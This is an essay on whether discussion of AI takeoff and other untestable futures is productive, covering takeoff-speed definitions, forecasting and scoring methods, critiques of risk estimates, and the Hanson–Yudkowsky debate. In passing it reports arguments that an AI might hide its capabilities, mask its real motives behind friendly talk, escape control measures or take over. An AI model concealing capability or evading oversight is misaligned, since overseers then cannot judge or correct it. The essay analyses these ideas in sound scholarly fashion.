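# Is It Productive to Discuss AI Takeoff and Other Futures That Cannot Yet Be Tested?

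## What is being discussed and why the facts are missing

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one. People have argued about how long it would last since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog. Some critics think the argument is pointless because nobody outside a secret project knows what the project has, so talk about where it leads is guesswork. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they said has less evidence than its title would lead one to expect.

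As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

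### Two measures of takeoff speed

People usually call a takeoff fast or slow according to how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the words this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), measuring from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when a machine is radically superintelligent. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

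Bostrom's reason for expecting a short interval is a feedback loop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the underlying equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most further improvement comes from the system's own work, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by this feedback loop.

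Many useful tools speed up their own development but are nowhere near crossover. In the guide's example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save about 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only slightly sooner. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. The guide's author broke his argument into steps and doubted that it held. The most disputable step was the assumption that human-level AI would either already be close to crossover or grow explosively before reaching it.

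Bostrom's milestones are also hard to date. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that can be checked against economic data. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at a little under 3% a year and takes around 25 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen in modern history.

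In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those would already transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

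The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. People who mix up the two can disagree without noticing that they are talking about different things. Bostrom timed the improvement and Christiano the impact, and they looked at different stretches of history. Weak AI systems might double the economy over four years, and the first human-level system might then become superintelligent in a week. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and a fast one by Bostrom's.

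Even when takeoff is measured only by output, whether it counts as slow or fast can depend on small differences. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a toy calculation in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
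|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | – |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 4. Over the four years before that, total output grew by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, total output would nearly triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow. In the threefold case, AI progress is steady, but in year 1 its effect on total output is too small to notice amid ordinary economic growth.

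Yudkowsky goes further in criticizing the output measure. He argues that growth figures could look normal until very late if regulators kept useful AI off the market for years, or if a deceptive AI hid how capable it was.

### Why the facts are missing

Some of the facts are missing because the event is in the future. No one can apply Christiano's test until world output has doubled in four years or in one, and neither has happened. People will eventually learn facts of this sort, though possibly too late to use them.

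Other facts already exist, but the people who have them withhold them. An obvious example is how much AI speeds up AI research. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but Anthropic concedes that they cannot show its effect on AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, look at such evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace, and states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential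 information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The everyday objection is right that this kind of ignorance is real. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that outsiders who infer the level of automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than laboratories that monitor it themselves. But the evidence is against the objection's further suggestion that somebody on the inside knows the answer. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were still significantly uncertain about it after seeing it. Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines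 and risk. Disclosure would therefore narrow the disagreement but probably not end it.

There are also facts that nobody can get safely, because the only decisive test would risk catastrophe. One is whether a method for keeping AI systems under control still works on a system much more capable than its overseers and free to act against them. Researchers can try the method on weaker systems, or on a strong one in confinement, but to settle the question completely someone would have to build the system and release it. If the method failed, there might be no second attempt. How much this matters depends on the speed of takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* explains that in a slow takeoff people could test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond, while in a fast one they would have to prepare everything without experimental trial and error.

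All of these obstacles apply to the question of how quickly AI would improve if AI systems did all the research. Nobody has yet automated all of it, a few companies own the best data on partial automation, and the full experiment would be an intelligence explosion. Any answer is therefore a hard-to-test claim, meaning one that no currently available observation can settle. But the obstacles call for different remedies. A critic who objects to secrecy is asking for data that could in principle be released. Mowshowitz, for instance, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

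### What "productive" can mean

A discussion of hard-to-test claims might leave people with more accurate beliefs. Most critics doubt this, and it is the most demanding standard because someone eventually has to compare the beliefs with what happened. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to AI forecasts do help predict the future. They point to trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware, and to how regularly models have improved as developers scaled them up.

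Discussion might also lead to better decisions, even without making anyone's forecast more accurate. Defense planners prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies, such as a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable they are. The RAND study recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI the same way. It adds that a forecast alone is often little help, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any available action would change that number.

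Finally, people who argue about something they cannot observe may work out what to measure. *Superintelligence 6* ended with a list of suggested research projects, including estimating how much extra researchers speed up computer science and how far organizations supply their own inputs. These questions were obscure when the book was new. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its code its own model writes, which bear directly on the second question. Sarma and colleagues propose using a similar measure as a tripwire, so that planners would revise any assumptions that depend on a long wait if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research.

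A discussion can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Two people might argue for a year without changing their probabilities, yet agree on which figure would change their minds. The discussion would have been useful in that respect, but it would not be evidence that either of them can predict the future.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

To judge how accurate beliefs are, we need a way to express degrees of belief and to grade them. For example, Ana's builder has promised to finish her kitchen renovation by June 1, and Ana thinks there is a 40% chance of that happening. Her 40% is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person expects something. It can apply to an event that will happen only once.

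Ana got the 40% from the builder's last 50 jobs, of which 20 finished on time. Those 50 jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases she compares the new one to, and 40% is the base rate, how often the outcome occurred among them. If she had looked only at the builder's ten smallest kitchens, and eight of those had finished on time, she would have started from 80%. She cannot tell from the records which set her own kitchen belongs to.

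Then the cabinets arrive early. Suppose this happens in 90% of the jobs that finish on time and 30% of those that finish late. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so early delivery is three times as probable if the job is going to finish on time. To update, Ana multiplies her odds by 3. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or a probability of about 67%. If early delivery were equally common in both kinds of job, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate would stay at 40%, even if the delivery felt encouraging.

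On June 1 she can grade herself with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the kitchen is ready, her 67% scores 0.11, while the original 40% would have scored 0.36. If it is late, her 67% scores 0.44, which is worse than the 0.16 she would have got by staying at 40%. The formula rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes 67% gets the best expected score by saying 67%. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, has the same property but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

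A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If Ana is calibrated and forecasts many renovations, about 70% of those she gives a 70% chance of finishing on time will do so. One kitchen is not enough to show whether she is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster may also be unable to tell which jobs will be late. If 40% of this builder's jobs finish on time, someone who gives every job a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing about how the jobs differ.

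The same tools apply to AI, but there is less relevant evidence to use them on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. No model had done so, so a base rate has to come from other inventions or upheavals, and people disagree about which ones are comparable. New evidence keeps arriving, but much of it has a likelihood ratio near 1. For example, one would expect the share of code written by AI to rise if Clark is right, but also if AI stalls at choosing which problems to work on, where Anthropic says large gaps remain. If the chance of seeing that rise were 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, seeing it would move a forecast of 60% only to 64%.

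A 60% forecast that resolves at the end of 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. That will be only one result, and measuring calibration takes dozens. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

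## Arguments about whether untestable claims can be judged at all

Some critics of the takeoff debate hold that without a test, one opinion about the future of AI is as good as another. The mildest critics ask for predictions that could turn out false, and many claims about takeoff can be reworded to meet that demand. A much harder objection to answer comes from critics who accept that people can put a probability on anything they like, but ask why anybody else should believe the number.

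### Falsifiability

The demand for refutable predictions comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to separate science from myth and metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper counted a theory as scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of relativity passed because it implied that light bends toward massive bodies, and Arthur Eddington's measurements in 1919 could have shown otherwise. Psychoanalysis failed because its followers could explain any behavior, whether a man drowned a child or dived in to save one. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory.

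Only some claims about takeoff meet this standard. Nothing could refute the claim that AI will someday improve itself explosively, because the claim has no deadline. The claim that some secret project is far ahead resembles "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. But many possible histories would contradict the prediction that a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's test will happen by 2050. That prediction is falsifiable now, even though nobody can finish checking it for decades.

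Popper thought unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and useful. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun at first yielded no predictions that could have refuted it, but astronomers later found ways to test it. A theory of AI takeoff may therefore be unscientific by Popper's criterion, but that is not a reason to think it false.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory of how a superintelligence would behave to make predictions about the weaker systems that come first, which is a more reasonable demand than a test on a superintelligence. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because they find no such predictions in it. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models and then declared their theory compatible with them. Popper's work offers a way to judge this kind of defense. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that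 Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This was legitimate because they could work out from it where to look, and they found Neptune in 1846. A revised theory of AI deserves the same credit if it makes new predictions.

The complaint fits poorly with another argument in the same essay. Barnett and colleagues point out that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although the theory "would most naturally predict" it. If so, the theory does make a prediction about existing systems, and the evidence counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its real motives were. They think friendly talk is therefore almost no evidence about those motives (a likelihood ratio near 1). They could be wrong, but the dispute is now about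 how strong the evidence is.

Falsifiability is also of little use for judging a forecast stated as a probability. Jack Clark's 60% forecast about AI training its own successor is compatible with either outcome, though a scoring rule can still grade it.

### Thought experiments

Much of the early writing on takeoff consisted of thought experiments. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* is a 2015 farewell post on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays. Its author had been running a reading group on those essays and concluded that they taught people to prefer thought experiments to real ones. In the comments, the author wrote, "Do NOT update on thought experiments, as thought experiments are not evidence." The author argued that Einstein used thought experiments to expose a confusion in the physics of his day, but that real experiments proved him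 right.

The post offers asteroid research as a model of how to study a danger properly. Scientists built telescopes to find the orbits of asteroids that cross the Earth's path, sent probes and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids were made of, and fired projectiles at high speed to learn how much damage an impact would do. The author wanted AI researchers to work the same way, for instance by running experiments to find out which methods of confining an AI work.

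One commenter replied that experiments are great when possible, but that nobody can run a randomized trial on universes with and without a particular AI safety institute. The commenter added that researchers who insist on experiments may end up studying questions that are easy to test instead of those that matter. Another commenter argued that choosing a hypothesis to test already involves judging it more plausible than its rivals. The author would not call that evidence, but conceded that reflection can expose an inconsistent belief or data a person has not fully taken into account.

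That concession covers much of what thought experiments do in the takeoff debate. The toy economy in which AI output triples every year contains no observations, yet anyone who worked through it would have to give up the belief that steady AI progress must produce steady economic growth. The toy economy cannot show whether real AI output will triple every year.

### Indirect evidence and silence

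Bayesians reply to both complaints that a claim can be open to evidence without a decisive test. An observation counts as evidence if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Nobody outside a secret project can inspect its models, but outsiders might notice its chip orders, its electricity use or the researchers it hires. Each of these can slightly shift the odds that a claim about the project is true.

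Hearing no news can also change how likely a claim seems. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that some secret AI project is far ahead of everything publicly known. He also thinks that half of such projects would have leaked by now, and that nobody would report a leak if there were no project. He has heard nothing. The chance of hearing nothing is 50% if the project exists and 100% if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. His odds go from 1:9 to 0.5:9, or a probability of about 5%.

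If only one such project in twenty leaks, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and Ben's probability falls only to about 9.5%. Whether "we would have heard about it" is a good argument therefore depends on the leak rate. Three years of silence would lower Ben's probability from 10% to 1.4% if the chance of a leak were 50% each year, but only to 8.7% if it were 5%.

Ben also cannot treat a leak as proof while treating silence as irrelevant. With a leak rate of one half, he has a 5% chance of hearing about the project and becoming certain, and a 95% chance of hearing nothing and ending up at 5.3%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two outcomes average to the 10% he started with. This is true for anyone who updates consistently, so if one result would raise a probability, the opposite result has to lower it.

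The leak rate is hard to estimate. Records of past secret projects include only those that someone eventually discovered, so they probably make leaks look more common than they are. Some silences are also evidence that a secret exists. Suppose a laboratory that used to publish its methods suddenly stops, and that laboratories do this in 60% of cases where they have a large secret lead but in only 10% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the probability of a secret lead from 10% to 40%. These inputs are invented, but people who disagree about a secret can use the same calculation to identify which inputs they disagree about.

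### Induction, deduction and track records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a stronger objection, because they accept most of this. They largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. But they ask how a forecaster could convince a skeptic that a particular number is right, and they know of only three ways.

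One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. Car insurers do this well because they have records of many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they use. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but in their view none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

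Even plenty of data may not be enough to make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

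Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory they trust. This works well for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system needs by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

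A forecaster who can't support an estimate by induction or deduction can still ask for trust on the basis of past accuracy, but skill at predicting elections doesn't demonstrate skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the estimates are very inconsistent, citing a 2022 tournament in which some participants' figures were at least 100 times as high as others'. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. titotal describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 2%. When the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of very rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million. That is lower by a factor of 600,000, a change so large that the answers can hardly count as estimates.

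Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, however, is limited to forecasts of extinction and to governments that want to justify costly restrictions. They think people can usefully forecast AI's performance on particular tasks or its economic effects, because such events recur and a forecaster can build a track record. Many questions about takeoff are of this kind, including how fast capabilities improve from year to year.

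Forecasters can make a question easy to settle by replacing it with a less important one. When the essay appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered too weak a definition to matter for policy.

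### The two-forecaster calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record could not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks, even in principle. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer many questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they say it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score with logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion with Brier scoring.

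To check this, let *p* be the true probability of an event and *e* be G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasts differ only when *p* is less than *e*. For such an event, F's expected advantage is:

- logarithmic score: *p* ln(*p*/*e*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *e*))
- Brier score: (*e* − *p*)²

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, these come to about *e*²/4 and *e*³/3, or 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck has to be small compared with that. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, works out at 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. F and G answer different questions, so their luck is independent and the variances add. The required number of questions for each forecaster is then

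*n* = 2 × variance × 1.645² / advantage²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 5% chance of the wrong result. This gives about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The essay's trillion is about right. Its hundred million is about 20 times too low, because the rough derivation in its footnote leaves out constant factors.

Both numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Nearly all of the noise comes from luck on events for which they would have given identical forecasts. If they answer the same questions, this luck cancels out, and only the variance of the difference between their scores matters. That variance is about *e*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *e*⁴/3 for the Brier score, and the factor of 2 disappears.

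| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed if the two sets differ | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if both answer the same set | 108,000 | 81,000 |

So roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough. The formula slightly underestimates the number because the result depends on a handful of rare events, and a more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000. But the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of the questions, so an evaluator could look at just the thousand or so on which G said 1% and F said less. If G were right, about 11 of those events would happen, but on average only about 5 would.

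Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If G's numbers were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the habit "simply empirically undetectable". They are still right that someone who is accurate about 300 ordinary rare events may be far off about AI, and that no number of questions about floods or coups would show it.

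Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upward. One reason is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. Another is that someone with a range of possible values in mind does best by reporting the mean rather than the median, which they think might better express the person's belief. Suppose Carla is 60% sure that a risk is one in a million and 40% sure that it is 2.5%. Her median is one in a million and her mean is about 1%. But 1% is her probability for the event, and the figure she should use if she wants to insure against it, so the scoring rule has not inflated her forecast.

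### Replies from forecasters

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a prediction about an event with no reference class. It is fair to ask how large an increase they expect. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

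A number is also easier to follow over time than a phrase. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast was 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, news outlets published articles saying that an invasion was unlikely or would not happen. The rising forecast was more useful than any of those articles, though it concerned an event that everyone could soon check.

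There is no such check for extinction, but a person's estimates can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose Dan puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, he would raise his estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand alone contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. Given his other two estimates, he can go to one in 10,000 at most. Eva, who starts at 10% and gives the attack an 80% chance, can go no higher than 12.5%. Both can see in advance that Dan would learn more from the attack than Eva would. Checking for consistency rules out some combinations of beliefs before the outcome is known, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

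### When the argument may be wrong

Carla's 1% was an average over two views of the risk. The same kind of averaging applies when someone has an argument for a probability but may have made a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write it this way:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A risk report can supply only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the risk. This makes up nearly all of the total, which is about a thousand times the report's own figure.

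One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, and observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however rare those are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five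 years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the flaw did not change the conclusion.

Doubt about an argument almost always raises a very small probability estimate and lowers a very large one. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, should estimate the overall risk at 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71%.

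The 5% in that sum is the weak point because it can't be derived from the argument. If it could be anything from 0 to 100%, the answer could be anything from 69% to 99%. The width of this range equals the chance that the argument is flawed. For a physics paper, that might be a tenth of a percentage point. Arguments about takeoff are much less secure, and someone who gives one of them an even chance of being sound has a range 50 points wide. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for such errors will inevitably have to guess, because they can't use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

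As a partial remedy, Ord and colleagues suggest using past error rates to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed, and adding independent arguments to reduce the chance that all of them are. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 9%. In the AI debate, though, the arguments often come from people who share assumptions and read each other's work, so a second argument may reduce the chance of error much less.

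### Ignorance and safety

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen took roughly the position that such large uncertainty is a reason to stop arguing and carry on. He wrote that nobody had much idea what would follow when the printing press or fossil fuels were new, and that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term effects of radical technologies. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also thought that long discussion makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed world would work.

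Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it would do. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want and put the risk at 1% because killing everyone is only one of them. The items on the list are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimate by adding more harmless ones.

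The same reasoning refutes Cowen's remark about specific scenarios. Suppose there are a thousand detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. If 300 of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 30%, even though each future is very unlikely.

Ignorance does not justify a high probability either. Alexander, who put the risk of extinction at 33%, suggests assigning 50% to a statement one knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Very few real questions are like that. titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

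Cowen's case included more than Alexander's label covers. He supported alignment work and had helped fund some of it. His main reason for going ahead with AI was that the long period of stability in American life was ending anyway, and AI at least offered something in return. He expected immense benefits, a longer period of American dominance and no workable international agreement to slow down. This comparison of alternatives could be correct, but each part of it is a prediction about the longer-term effects of AI or the politics around it, and Cowen had just said that nobody is good at making such predictions.

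## Reasoning by analogy: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

When there is no record of similar events to count, people often reason from one or two events that seem similar in some important way. Hanson and Yudkowsky started debating AI takeoff in 2008 and were soon arguing about when this kind of reasoning works. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and many of the comments. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion in which a single AI system becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

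Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks were already worth considering. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

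Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which sends its business plan to a venture capitalist. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in secret, using each version to build the next. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

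He then described a real team that had come close to trying it. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hardly anyone else understood so early what computers would be good for. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

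Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Hanson asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, anyone should expect a small team's AI to improve itself until it can take over the world.

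Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps with very little of the work that goes into inventing a better mouse. He described feedback loops with a number *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, for how much further improvement each improvement produces. If the first improvement is *g* and *k* is less than 1, the total is

*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g* / (1 − *k*)

Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first round makes it 20% faster and each later round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 25%. If that ratio, *k*, were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the total would approach 200%. If *k* were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

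Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's *k* was tiny, partly because better editing tools speed up typing but not thinking. If Engelbart expected them to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, the real gain would be 2%. Another reason was that Engelbart's team got nearly all of its technology from outside. A team that creates 1% of the progress it uses, and becomes 50% more productive, speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky conceded that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, and he expected an AI that could rewrite its own thinking to be more like that.

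Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because only a narrow range of conditions would lead to anything in between. Hanson compared this to a start-up that has modeled demand for its product in many ways. In nearly all the models, sales grow either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster, and in the fast ones the company makes billions. An investor should still be skeptical, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Hanson added that economies contain many loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, yet the usual result is steady exponential growth. His point about the start-up is sound. The formula shows that a small change in *k* can make an enormous difference, but it doesn't give the value of *k* for a real AI.

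### Tested concepts and new situations

Hanson did not like to call his method analogy. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he explained that every way of thinking about a thing ignores some of its features to emphasize others. A hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry, while its texture and color determine how it would look on a wall. A hammer and a mask with the same texture and color are therefore alike for a decorator but not for someone packing a tool kit. Hanson concluded that whether a similarity is deep or superficial depends on the question. He thought the right concepts for takeoff came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them for decades. In those terms, he considered the arrival of humans, farming and industry relevantly similar to the arrival of machine intelligence.

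In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson turned this into a rule. New theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them first on familiar cases, where they know a lot, and apply only the successful ones to remote cases. For example, an astronomer who wants to explain the vast empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first ask where to find or make some nearby.

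Yudkowsky questioned where the concepts came from. In his view, anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has nearly assumed the conclusion. "Whence Your Abstractions?" contrasts two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first is to observe that other people who drank it died. The second, which is the only one available for a poison nobody has drunk, is to work out from chemistry that hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles.

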